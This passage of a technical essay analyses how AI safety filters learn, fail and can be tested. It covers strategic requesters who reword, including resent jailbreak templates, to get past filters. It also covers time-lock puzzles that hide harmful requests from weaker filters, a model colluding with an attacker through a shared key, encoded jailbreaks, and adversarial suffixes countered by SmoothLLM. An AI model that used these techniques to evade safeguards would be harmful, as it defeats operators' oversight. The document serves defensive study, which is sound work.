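or about 6,600 here. This figure includes the constants, and it is still only about a fifth of what the adversary can force on any deterministic policy.

### Easy, hard and unlearnable sets of rules

Whether randomisation brings such a gain depends on how long a string of false alarms the rules allow. In such a string, every request turns out to be permitted, even though some rule consistent with all the earlier results forbids it. Raman and colleagues define the effective width, which equals 1 when the length of these strings is limited. Chase and Mehalel call sets of rules with this limit easy. A set is hard if the strings can be arbitrarily long but the Littlestone dimension is finite, and unlearnable if the dimension is infinite.

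The table gives the order of the number of mistakes when the operator reviews only flagged requests and the best rule makes $k \geq 1$ mistakes. It omits logarithms and constants that depend on the set of rules.

| Kind of set | Example | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Every message but one is forbidden | $k$ | $k$ |
| Hard | Only one message is forbidden | $\sqrt{kT}$ | $k+\sqrt{T}$ |
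| Unlearnable | A threshold on a continuous score | $T$ | $T/2$ |

The policy for an easy set flags a request whenever any surviving rule would flag it. If one rule is perfect, this policy never allows a breach, and the limit on list length also limits its false refusals. It is therefore suitable even under any-breach loss, as long as the operator can tolerate those refusals. When every message but one is forbidden, the policy makes only one mistake, which is to refuse the permitted message.

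Every finite set of rules is easy by this definition, but the hidden constant can be very large. If a risk score has a million possible values, a requester can send them in ascending order, and each could be the first forbidden one. The policy for easy sets might then make a million false refusals. The Littlestone dimension of this set of rules is only 19, so the $3\sqrt{LT}$ bound limits the mistakes to at most about 13,100 over a million requests. Which bound is more useful depends on how many requests the filter will handle.

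### Choosing what to review first

A live system has to take requests in the order they arrive, but an operator with a backlog of held requests can choose which to review next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a learner who knows all the items in advance and picks which to judge next. They compare this learner to a company that reads every job application and then decides whom to interview.

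This freedom can matter much more than randomness. With a threshold on a continuous score, the operator can start with the highest score and work down, refusing each request until the reviewer finds a permitted one. Everything below it is also permitted, so the operator makes only one mistake on an otherwise unlearnable problem. The problem of a single forbidden message is still hard, because the backlog may again contain 1,000 messages with 1,000 copies of each.

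When one rule is perfect, deterministic policies achieve all of Devale and colleagues' upper bounds, and the lower bounds also apply to randomised policies. For the hard sets, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ for $n$ items if the adversary can choose the outcomes as the sequence proceeds. This gap disappears if the adversary has to commit to a rule at the start.

### Certainty or a lower average

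Chase and Mehalel give several reasons to prefer a deterministic policy when one is sufficient. Its mistake bound holds every time, not just on average, and is the same for oblivious and adaptive adversaries. It needs no random numbers, which may take substantial resources to generate, so the operator needn't worry that an adversary knows how the system generates them. When one rule is perfect, Cover's argument for randomising no longer applies.

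These are good reasons when certainty multiplies the number of mistakes by a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$. They are weaker for a hard set with an imperfect best rule, where certainty raises the number of mistakes from about 2,000 to 31,600. If a randomised policy averages 2,000 mistakes, the chance that it makes 31,600 or more is at most about 6%, because a higher chance would push the average above 2,000.

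A more serious concern is that Raman and colleagues state their randomised bounds, on which the figure of 2,000 depends, for an oblivious adversary. Whether the adversary is oblivious matters less with full feedback, because the policy's weights depend only on past outcomes, which the operator sees whatever the random draws were. Filmus and colleagues even let the adversary see the policy's current probabilities before choosing the outcome. In apple tasting, the draws determine which outcomes the operator sees, so they also affect the policy's later decisions.

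Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's method of random checks should still work against an adaptive requester when one rule is perfect. Each check is a fresh draw, so earlier verdicts don't reveal when the next check will come, and the expected number of mistakes is calculated in the same way. When the best rule errs $k$ times, Raman and colleagues' proof compares the policy with one rule at a time, but if the requester is adaptive, which rule turns out best can depend on the draws. The proof therefore doesn't establish the figure of 2,000 for adaptive requesters, while the deterministic bound of order 31,600 applies to them too.

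## Requesters who reword to get through

The learning policies described so far treat each request as given. In practice, people who know what a filter accepts change their requests to suit it, whether their purpose is permitted or forbidden. Online strategic classification is the theory of learning under these conditions. The usual example is a bank that uses credit scores to decide on loans. Applicants open or close credit cards to raise their scores, which doesn't make them any more likely to repay.

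### A graph of possible versions

In the model, each version of a request is a point in a graph. A line joins two versions if someone who would naturally send one could send the other instead. $D$ is the largest number of lines that meet at any point, so no requester has more than $D$ alternatives to their original version.

Suppose a service answers questions about hazardous chemicals only for professionals. A message can arrive plain or with one of four credentials attached:

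```
               credential 1
                    |
credential 4 ---- plain ---- credential 2
                    |
               credential 3
```

Professionals hold all four credentials but attach one only if they need to, so they start at the centre and can move to any outer point. Each impostor has forged one credential and attaches it from the start, and can remove it but has no other to replace it with. Here $D$ is 4. The operator believes that there is one credential impostors cannot forge, but doesn't know which. That leaves four candidate rules, each answering only messages with one particular credential.

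A round goes like this:

1. The operator announces a rule, for instance to answer plain messages and refuse all others.
2. An adversary who knows the rule chooses the next requester, an impostor with a forged credential 2.
3. The requester changes the message only if this turns a refusal into an answer. The impostor removes the credential and gets an answer.
4. The operator sees the plain message and then learns that the request was forbidden, but never sees the original version.

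The operator learns nothing about the credentials from this breach, because an impostor with any of the four could have sent the same plain message. If the operator had announced rule 1 and met an impostor with credential 1, the breach would at least have eliminated that rule.

The theory counts total errors and compares them with those of the best single rule. Let $\ell(h, r)$ be 1 if rule $h$ gives requester $r$ the wrong outcome after $r$ has responded to $h$, and 0 otherwise. If the operator uses rule $h_t$ for requester $r_t$, the regret after $T$ requests is

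$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(h_t, r_t) \;-\; \min_{h} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(h, r_t).$$

The comparison assumes that requesters would have exploited the best rule too.

### The cost of a deterministic policy

Following the majority of the surviving rules works well when requests are fixed, but it can fail forever when requesters can reword them. Each of the four rules here accepts a different credential and none accepts a plain message, so the majority refuses everything. When a professional sends a plain message, the refusal is a mistake. But under any one of the four rules, the professional would have attached the credential it accepts and got an answer, so the operator can't discard any of them and refuses the next professional too.

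Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, prove that on this graph an adversary can make any deterministic policy wrong on every request. If the policy answers plain messages, the adversary sends any impostor. If it refuses plain messages but accepts some credential, the adversary sends an impostor who has forged that credential. If it refuses everything, the adversary sends a professional. At most one of the $D$ rules would have been wrong in each round, so after $T$ requests the policy has made $T$ mistakes and the best rule at most $T/D$. Even if one rule has to be perfect, the adversary can force $D-1$ mistakes. With 100 credentials that is 99 mistakes, compared with at most six for majority voting among 100 rules when nobody can change a request.

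Their remedy is to lower the threshold for answering. The policy accepts a version if at least a share $1/(D+2)$ of the surviving rules accept it. After a breach, it discards every rule that accepts the submitted version. After a false refusal, it discards every rule that refuses that version and all the alternatives its author had. A refused requester has not changed anything, since no change would have helped, so the operator knows what those alternatives were. There are at most $D+1$ versions to consider, including the original, and fewer than a share $1/(D+2)$ of the rules accept each one. More than a share $1/(D+2)$ must therefore refuse them all. Each mistake thus removes at least that share of the rules, which limits the total for $N$ rules to

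$$(D+2)\ln N.$$

For 100 credentials and 100 rules, the limit is about 470 mistakes. A weighted version makes at most $e(D+2)(\ln N + k)$ mistakes when the best rule makes $k$.

Later work narrowed the gap between these bounds. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) showed that the worst case for deterministic policies is about $L \times D$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $L$ is the ordinary Littlestone dimension of the rules. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) then found the exact bound for every combination of rules and graph when one rule is perfect. It extends Littlestone's tree of forced mistakes. At each fork, a false refusal adds one branch, while a breach adds a branch for every version the requester might have submitted. The depth of the deepest complete tree is the best possible mistake bound.

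This number can be far below $L \times D$. If every requester can produce every version, a rule that accepts at least one version accepts everyone. The operator can then only answer everybody or refuse everybody, and learns which is right after at most one mistake, however large $D$ is.

### Seeing the odds or seeing the draw

A randomised policy can draw a new rule for each requester. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang study two settings. In the first, requesters know the probabilities but must choose their wording before the draw. In the second, they see the drawn rule before choosing. In both, the adversary knows only the probabilities when deciding who comes next.

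Suppose the operator picks one of the four credentials at random and answers only messages that carry it. The adversary sends whichever professional or impostor is most likely to cause an error.

| | Always credential 1 | Random credential, kept secret | Random credential, then revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusing a professional | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Chance of answering an impostor | 100% | 25% | 25% |

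If the operator keeps the randomly drawn credential secret, professionals have to guess which one to attach and usually guess wrong. If the operator reveals it, professionals attach the right one, while an impostor with only one forged credential still has a one-in-four chance that it matches.

Changing the probabilities in the secret draw doesn't prevent frequent mistakes. A professional sends the version with the highest chance of acceptance. If that chance is below one half, the operator refuses the professional more than half the time. If it is one half or more, some impostor can send the same version and gets through at least as often. The adversary can therefore force at least $T/2$ mistakes on average, while the best rule makes at most $T/D$, so regret grows in proportion to the number of requests whenever $D$ is above 2. Penalising changes doesn't solve the problem either. In an example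 from Ahmadi and colleagues, each change reduces the requester's gain by a little over half the value of an answer, and the adversary can still force errors on about a quarter of requests.

When the draw is revealed, the chance of an error is the weighted average of the chances under the individual rules. Randomised weighted majority depends on this property. It fails when the draw is secret, because requesters then respond to the mix, which can do worse than every rule in it. Each of the four rules alone would have served every professional, but the secret mix refuses three out of four of them.

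The operator still doesn't see the original versions of requests, so it can't always tell how the other rules would have done. The 2023 method addresses this by answering every request at random moments. Nobody then has a reason to reword their request, so the operator sees the original and can score every rule on it. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) improves on this by also using ordinary refusals, which reveal the original version too. The table compares the results for a million requests, 100 rules and $D = 100$.

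| Policy | Regret | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | at least $(1 - 1/D)\,T$ | 990,000 |
| Secret draw | at least $(\tfrac12 - 1/D)\,T$ | 490,000 |
| Revealed draw, oblivious adversary (2023) | order $T^{2/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}$ | 16,600 |
| Revealed draw, adaptive adversary (2023) | order $T^{3/4}(\ln TN)^{1/4}$ | 65,500 |
| Revealed draw, adaptive adversary (2026) | order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ | 2,100 |

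On the credential graph, an adversary can force the figures given for secret draws and deterministic policies. The figures for revealed draws are guarantees for any known graph, with constants omitted. With so few rules, a standard method that learns only about the rule in use would already have had lower regret than the 65,500, of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, or about 21,500. The 2026 bound has the same order as the best possible bound for requests that nobody can change.

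All of this concerns total-error loss. Hutton and colleagues' method answers everything with probability $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$, which comes to about 2,100 of the million requests, and any forbidden request among them gets through. An operator who can't tolerate a single breach could not use it. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues note that refusing everything instead would expose the original versions just as well. However, a learning policy also commits breaches while it follows rules that turn out to be wrong.

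### How much a random draw can save

When one rule is perfect, drawing a rule at random and revealing it can greatly reduce mistakes on the credential graph. Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang analyse a policy that draws from the rules it has not yet eliminated. An impostor with credential 7 gets through only if the policy draws rule 7. After any other draw, the impostor gains nothing by changing credentials and submits credential 7, so the operator can eliminate rule 7 without a breach. With $D$ credentials, the expected number of mistakes is at most $\ln D$, which is 4.6 for 100 credentials, compared with at least 99 for a deterministic policy. When requesters do not strategically change what they submit, randomising reduces expected mistakes by at most a factor of two.

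Hutton and colleagues show that this gain is not general. They construct a graph in which one forbidden requester can satisfy every rule except the right one. After each breach, the operator sees which version got through, but this eliminates only the rule just used. Even an operator who chooses at random therefore has to go through the rules almost one by one. Answering or refusing everything for a moment would expose the requester's original version. But the adversary knows the operator's probabilities, and if the chance of doing this rises above the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$, the adversary sends a different requester for whom it is a mistake.

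For the worst graphs, any policy therefore makes at least on the order of

$$\min\big(\sqrt{TL},\; LD\big)$$

mistakes. Once $T$ exceeds $LD^2$, this is the same order as the lower bound for deterministic policies. With $L = 1$ and $D = 100$, that happens after 10,000 requests. For shorter sequences, they give a randomised policy with at most on the order of $\sqrt{TL\log D}$ mistakes, which improves on the known deterministic guarantees.

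Randomising looks even safer when no adversary chooses the requesters. In that setting, Geary and Gouk (2025) find in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that the best randomised classifier is always at least as accurate as the best deterministic one, and is more accurate under certain conditions.

### Why secrecy helps in one game and hurts in the other

In the one-attempt game, randomising between filters gives the operator no benefit if the requester sees which filter will run. When requesters can reword, revealing the chosen filter helps because the requester is no longer the operator's opponent. The opponent is an adversary who chooses which requester arrives and wants the operator to make mistakes. The requester only wants an answer, and if the requester is a professional, the operator wants to give one.

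The draw also stays hidden from the adversary until it is too late to send someone else. Similarly, the examiner in an oral exam keeps the question secret until the candidate has sat down, then has to reveal it so that the candidate can answer it.

A security game also counts every attack that gets through, whereas regret counts only mistakes beyond those the best announced rule would have made. Low regret therefore does not protect an operator when forbidden requesters can satisfy every available rule. Suppose the ten-filter operator faces 1,000 forbidden requests, and each requester can recast theirs as any of the ten attack types. Whichever filter the operator announces, all 1,000 get through. An operator who reveals a fresh draw each time also lets all 1,000 through, yet has zero regret. With secret draws, only about 100 get through.

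Whether to reveal the random draw or keep it secret depends on what each group of requesters can do. Revealing it works better when permitted requesters can pass every form of a test and forbidden requesters can pass only some. Secrecy works better when forbidden requesters could exploit the gaps in any filter they knew was running, as long as permitted requesters don't need to know which one it is.

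### Rewording in natural language

An operator might be able to list the credentials each requester could send, but a list of all the ways to word a request would be enormous. *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* (2018) describes hand-built networks that each hold up to hundreds of thousands of English translations of one Arabic or Chinese sentence, and even these cover only some of the possibilities. A request of several sentences would have many more versions.

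Hutton and colleagues' $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ bound doesn't depend on $D$, so a large $D$ is not a problem in itself. But their method has to know which versions of a request the requester could have sent, so that it can work out how the other rules would have treated that requester. According to Hutton and colleagues, earlier work on the problem posed in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) proved that without this knowledge, the number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of rules. With a million candidate rules, that could mean on the order of a million mistakes, whereas majority voting on fixed requests makes at most 19.

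Partial knowledge of the graph helps somewhat. With a small change, the deterministic policy of Ahmadi and colleagues still works if the operator's graph contains every real possibility plus some false ones, but $D$ in the bound then counts the false ones too. Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang let the operator start with a list of candidate graphs that includes the right one. Their policy combines the listed graphs into one, so its bound also depends on a larger $D$. For natural language, either approach would give a bound too large to be useful.

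A simpler model, which may be more realistic, assumes that a requester can turn any wording of a question into any other. The filter then effectively refuses the question only if it refuses every wording. If there are 100,000 wordings, a filter that refuses 99.99% of them still lets ten through.

Existing filters are inconsistent when requests are reworded. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six filter models on paraphrases that kept the meaning. When a model was confident that a text was unsafe, its label flipped at rates between 36% and 75%, compared with less than 1% when it was confident that a text was safe. Several of the higher rates are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that those groups contained few unsafe texts.

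The model also assumes that a request stays forbidden however the requester changes it. This holds when the requester adds a credential, because the question stays the same. But rewording a question can change what the answer contains, and a poisoner who softens a question until it is harmless gets a harmless answer. Some lines in a graph of wordings therefore lead to versions that are no longer useful to the poisoner.

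Real requesters also do not see the rule and find the best reply to it. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study requesters who respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one after it. They find that hiding the current rule from these requesters can backfire. Depending on the case, it multiplies the mistakes that an adversary can force on a deterministic policy by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, or by the largest number of versions that requesters can turn into the same version. The result assumes that some rule would make no mistakes even if everyone knew it, which is a generous assumption for a language filter.

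Chat logs suggest that many people hardly reword at all. *RAW* (2026) pairs refused requests with similar ones that the model answered. In one group of 739 pairs, 455 were almost identical, and near-verbatim resubmission was the most common pattern. One user sent the same jailbreak template twice, gave up when the model refused it and carried on when the model answered. Resending the same text gains nothing against a deterministic filter, but it may get through one that makes a new random decision each time. The logs also contain variants of a role-play template circulating among users, so a requester with no skill at rewording can borrow a version that someone else has found.

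## What can be proved or measured about a filter

An operator who has chosen a filter, randomised or deterministic, still needs to know how often it will fail. Part of the answer can be proved in advance. For some rules, no filter can always be right, and for some small changes to a request, the verdict is guaranteed to stay the same. The operator has to test for the rest, which is hard when failures are rare and a requester can send requests that the tests didn't cover.

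### Rules that no program can apply perfectly

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose an operator wants a filter to block all code that would delete a user's files and pass all other code. Someone could write code that runs an unrelated program, then deletes the files only if that program stops. To always judge such code correctly, the filter would have to determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Mathematicians call a rule like the operator's undecidable.

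Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that chance does not get around the problem. They assume that the rule is undecidable, that the model can produce any finite text, and that the filter always reaches a verdict, however its coins fall. For at least one output, the filter is then wrong with probability one half or more. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the filter were wrong with probability below one half on every output.
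2. Since it always reaches a verdict, the number of coins it can toss on any given output has a limit.
3. Another program could therefore try every possible sequence of tosses and work out exactly how often the filter blocks that output.
4. By always giving the more frequent verdict, this program would apply the rule perfectly without any randomness, which is impossible for an undecidable rule.

A deterministic filter is certain to be wrong on some outputs. Randomising can lower the worst-case error rate to one half, but no further, and a filter can reach that rate by ignoring the text and tossing a fair coin.

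The theorem doesn't limit the average error. Amer and colleagues point out that, for any rule and any mix of outputs, a finite list covers nearly all traffic. A filter that passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else never allows a breach and rarely blocks a permitted output. Such a filter always exists, but for an undecidable rule no general procedure can build one from every list. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a model that stops at a maximum length, because it has finitely many possible outputs.

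But a low average error gives little assurance against an adversary. If one use in 1,000 comes from someone who gets a forbidden output past the filter one time in ten, the operator should expect about one breach every 10,000 uses, no matter how well the filter handles ordinary traffic.

Sometimes the operator can avoid the problem by waiting to check code until it runs. A monitor that can stop each command only has to detect a deletion when it is about to happen. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can be exact if it observes every action and the operator can list the harmful ones.

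### Requests that take too long to recognise

A filter can also fail because it has too little computing power. Most filters are much smaller than the model they protect, since a filter of equal size would roughly double the computation for each request. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, a requester can disguise harmful requests so well that no filter much faster than the model can tell them from harmless ones.

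The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a long series of steps to solve, even with many processors. The usual example, from 1996, asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes has a shortcut, and everyone else apparently has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut. A later version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), also names one-way functions as an assumption. Naor and Yogev needed these too, but there the cryptography hid the filter's choices from the requester, and here it hides the request from the filter.

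In the construction, the requester locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and uses the result in place of random numbers when generating an innocent prompt. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from any other. The model has enough time to solve it, so it recovers the hidden request and answers it.

The formal theorem covers every filter below the time limit, including randomised ones. If no deterministic filter can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, choosing among such filters at random can't either. A filter that refuses 2% of harmless prompts will therefore refuse only about 2% of the disguised ones. In the ten-filter example, an operator who ran all ten and refused any prompt that at least one of them flagged would stop at most about 20% of the disguised prompts, as long as the ten together were still much faster than the model.

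The theorem concerns a purpose-built model that looks for a hidden puzzle in every prompt and solves it. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter has to work for any model, because whoever runs the filter can't look inside the model. That is a fair objection to a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that an ordinary model has this weakness. They also prove a version in which the model and the requester share a secret key. This version defeats filters far more powerful than the model, but it requires a model that collaborates with the attacker.

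The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. Encoding 1,097 jailbreak prompts in various simple ways raised the share that got past Llama Guard, a commercial-style filter, from 34% to between 66% and 88%. But the filter was also given the decoded request in plain text, so a lack of computing power can't explain its failures. The result shows only that the filter performed worse when the conversation had an unusual format.

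### Certificates from averaging

Chance can also help to prove that a filter is reliable. One way is randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image that Lucas and colleagues tested with repeated submissions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ideal version with infinitely many copies. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed one is

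$$g(x) = \text{the label that } f(x+\varepsilon) \text{ takes most often},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. Despite the name, $g$ is deterministic, because an image always has the same most common label. The noise is only a way of taking an average over nearby images, so the protection doesn't depend on keeping it secret.

Suppose there are two labels and $f$ gives the leading one to a share $p$ of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ keeps this label under every change to the image smaller than

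$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. A small change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a small distance, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote can't move far. In the worst case, a change of size $d$ lowers the leading share from $p$ to

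$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big),$$

which reaches one half exactly when $d = R$.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 99\%$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. On ImageNet, the best of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers gave a correct and certified label to 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and to 12% at a radius of 3.

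A real system has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies. Cohen and colleagues normally use 100,000 and accept a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the highest lower bound on $p$ at that confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$, which certifies a radius of $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000.

Using fewer copies per vote takes less computation for everyday decisions, but makes random errors more likely. If an image filter uses smoothing with the figures above, and a requester alters a forbidden image by 1.0, which is within the certified radius, the share of copies that favour refusal may fall from 99% to 63%. A vote of 100 copies then wrongly allows the image about 0.3% of the time, so someone who submits it 1,000 times has well over a 90% chance of at least one breach. With 1,000 copies per vote, that chance is practically zero.

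For changes close to the edge of the radius, the vote may be almost evenly split, and then no fixed number of copies is enough. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which limits the chance of a wrong label to a level the operator picks. Attackers can force it to abstain often. A refusal system can treat every abstention as a refusal, but it will then also refuse ordinary users when the procedure abstains on their requests. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, with the limit at 0.1%, the procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

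### From images to prompts

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied the idea to language models. Their main target was an attack in which a program tunes a string of odd characters, appended to a harmful request, until the model complies. They found that these strings usually stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of each prompt, randomly alters a share of the characters in each, and gets a reply to every copy. It takes a vote on whether the replies are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority.

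The attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama 2, two open models. Using more than six copies of each request, with characters replaced at random, cut both rates to below 1%. The defence multiplies the computation for each request by the number of copies. It also makes the model less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters altered, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

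SmoothLLM comes with a guarantee, which rests on the assumption that an attack string fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. From this one can calculate the probability $\alpha$ that a single altered copy gets a harmless reply. The vote over $N$ copies then blocks the attack with probability

$$\sum_{j=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{j}\,\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{N-j}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $N$ is 10, this comes to 99.4%. That is high for one attempt, but if every submission gets fresh alterations, someone who sends the same prompt 1,000 times has a 99.8% chance of at least one breach.

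The assumption rarely holds. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks still work as more characters change and found that the rate falls gradually and levels off above zero. In one of their fitted curves, about 10% of attacks still worked after ten changes, and about 4% seemed to work however many characters changed. They propose a weaker assumption, that after $k$ changes an attack works with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and derive a certificate from it.

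$\varepsilon$ is hard to estimate because the assumption is about a single attack string, while Kumarappan and Mehrotra's success rates pool many prompts. A pooled rate of 5% could mean that every string survives 5% of the alterations, or that one string in twenty survives them all. The vote stops nearly everything in the first case, but in the second it never stops the surviving string, which is the one a requester would keep. Kumarappan and Mehrotra caution that their curves may not hold for other attacks or for models larger than the two 7-billion-parameter models they tested.

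Altering characters is also less effective against attacks in ordinary language, because a model can understand a persuasive story despite typing errors. Against one such attack, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) notes that such alterations can also make harmless requests unintelligible to the model, and proposes changes that preserve the meaning instead.

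Robey and colleagues tested an attack designed against their defence, SmoothLLM, and it worked no better than the original attack. But they had to tune it against a simplified stand-in for SmoothLLM, so a more direct attack might do better.

### How many clean trials are enough

Without a certificate, an operator can send forbidden requests and count the breaches. Suppose $n$ independent trials produce none. If the true failure rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. The operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The highest rate that remains is

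$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a filter has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate is probably below 1%. The upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

Under any-breach loss, the failure rate must be much lower. To keep the chance of any breach in 10,000 independent attempts below 5%, it can be at most about 5 in a million. Demonstrating such a rate takes about 600,000 trials if none produces a breach, and more than 900,000 if one does. As a rule of thumb, the operator needs about 58 clean trials for every attempt a requester might make. If the judge that scores the trials misses half of all breaches, the operator needs twice as many.

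These figures don't specify which requests to test. With a randomised filter, the operator could run all 600,000 trials on a single request, but the bound would then cover only that request. With a deterministic filter, one trial per request is enough, except that batching can accidentally flip a language model's decision. If each trial uses a request drawn at random from a large pool, the bound covers the average breach rate over the pool. If one request in a million always gets through and the rest never do, the filter has a 55% chance of passing 600,000 such trials without a breach, yet an attacker who finds such a request will succeed on the first try.

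### Testing against a requester who adapts

A fixed list of test requests also can't show how well a requester could do by adapting to verdicts. If the ten-filter operator keeps one hidden filter throughout, a test of 1,000 requests split evenly among the attack types would record a 10% failure rate. A requester who adapts, however, gets nearly everything through. If the list left out the one type that the filter misses, the test would record no breaches, which would suggest a failure rate below 0.3%.

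The operator can instead treat a whole attack as one trial. Suppose testers run 59 separate campaigns of 10,000 attempts each, and may use what they learn in a campaign to choose its next attempt. If none achieves a breach, the operator can be 95% confident that such a campaign succeeds less than 5% of the time. This takes 590,000 attempts, about as many as before, but the attempts within a campaign no longer have to be independent. The conclusion holds only for attackers like the testers, so a more skilful attacker may still succeed. This is why Amer and colleagues recommend stating the pattern of use and the adversary alongside any tolerated error rate.

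### Extrapolating from a few attempts

When some attempts do succeed, an operator can save trials by fitting a curve. Feng and colleagues call their method for this SABER. It rests on the Beta distribution described earlier, with its parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. From the number of successes in $n$ attempts at each request, SABER finds the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. If $U_n$ is the share of requests still unbroken after $n$ attempts, the most accurate version predicts

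$$U_N \approx U_n \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, about 20% should still be unbroken after 1,000. In a simulation with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues found that 50 attempts per request gave nearly as good a fit as 1,000.

The fitted numbers apply to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and Feng and colleagues warn that the numbers may change if the requests do. The method also assumes that attempts at the same request are independent, so it doesn't account for a requester who learns from refusals.

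Extrapolation is least helpful for the strongest filters, because it relies on observed breaches. If no attempt succeeds, the best-fitting distribution has no risk at all, and the method predicts that no number of attempts will ever succeed. The $3/n$ rule at least gives an upper limit on the risk in that case. Feng and colleagues' main test extrapolated from 100 attempts to 1,000, which is a much smaller step than from 100 to the hundreds of thousands that many accounts could send together.

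### Searching a deterministic filter

Lucas and colleagues argue that developers should prefer deterministic defences partly because these are easier to search for errors. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, too many to try every combination, so they choose between one and six directions in which to change the image and test every point on a grid along those directions, up to 531,441 points. They also run a standard attack program, limited to the same directions, that follows the slope of the classifier's scores towards an error. If the grid search finds errors that the program misses, the defence has probably made its errors harder to find without removing them.

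They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that earlier research had already broken. Of the images for which any of their search methods found an error, the grid found errors for 95%, a single run of the attack program for 63%, and 20 runs for 91%. On an undefended classifier, one run found errors for 92% of such images and ten runs for all of them. A tester who relied on one run would have overestimated the defence's protection.

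The same search takes many more queries when verdicts are random. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at a single point takes about 300 queries, so a grid of 531,441 points would need about 160 million queries.

An operator can sometimes check every possible random draw instead of treating the draws as unknown. In the ten-filter example, running each filter once on a test request gives the exact probability of a breach, without hundreds of repeats. This works whenever the draw has only a few possible outcomes, but not for continuous noise or a language model's sampled replies. For those cases, Lucas and colleagues suggest that developers also test a version with fixed random numbers. That helps only if the two versions behave alike, which was not the case for the diffusion defence they tested.

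Searching text has similar limits. If each word of a ten-word request has three possible forms, there are 59,049 versions, and an operator can run a deterministic filter on all of them before launch. The operator then knows for certain how the filter treats those versions, but not any others. A requester with enough queries can run the same search, and any version they find that gets through will keep getting through until the operator changes the filter.
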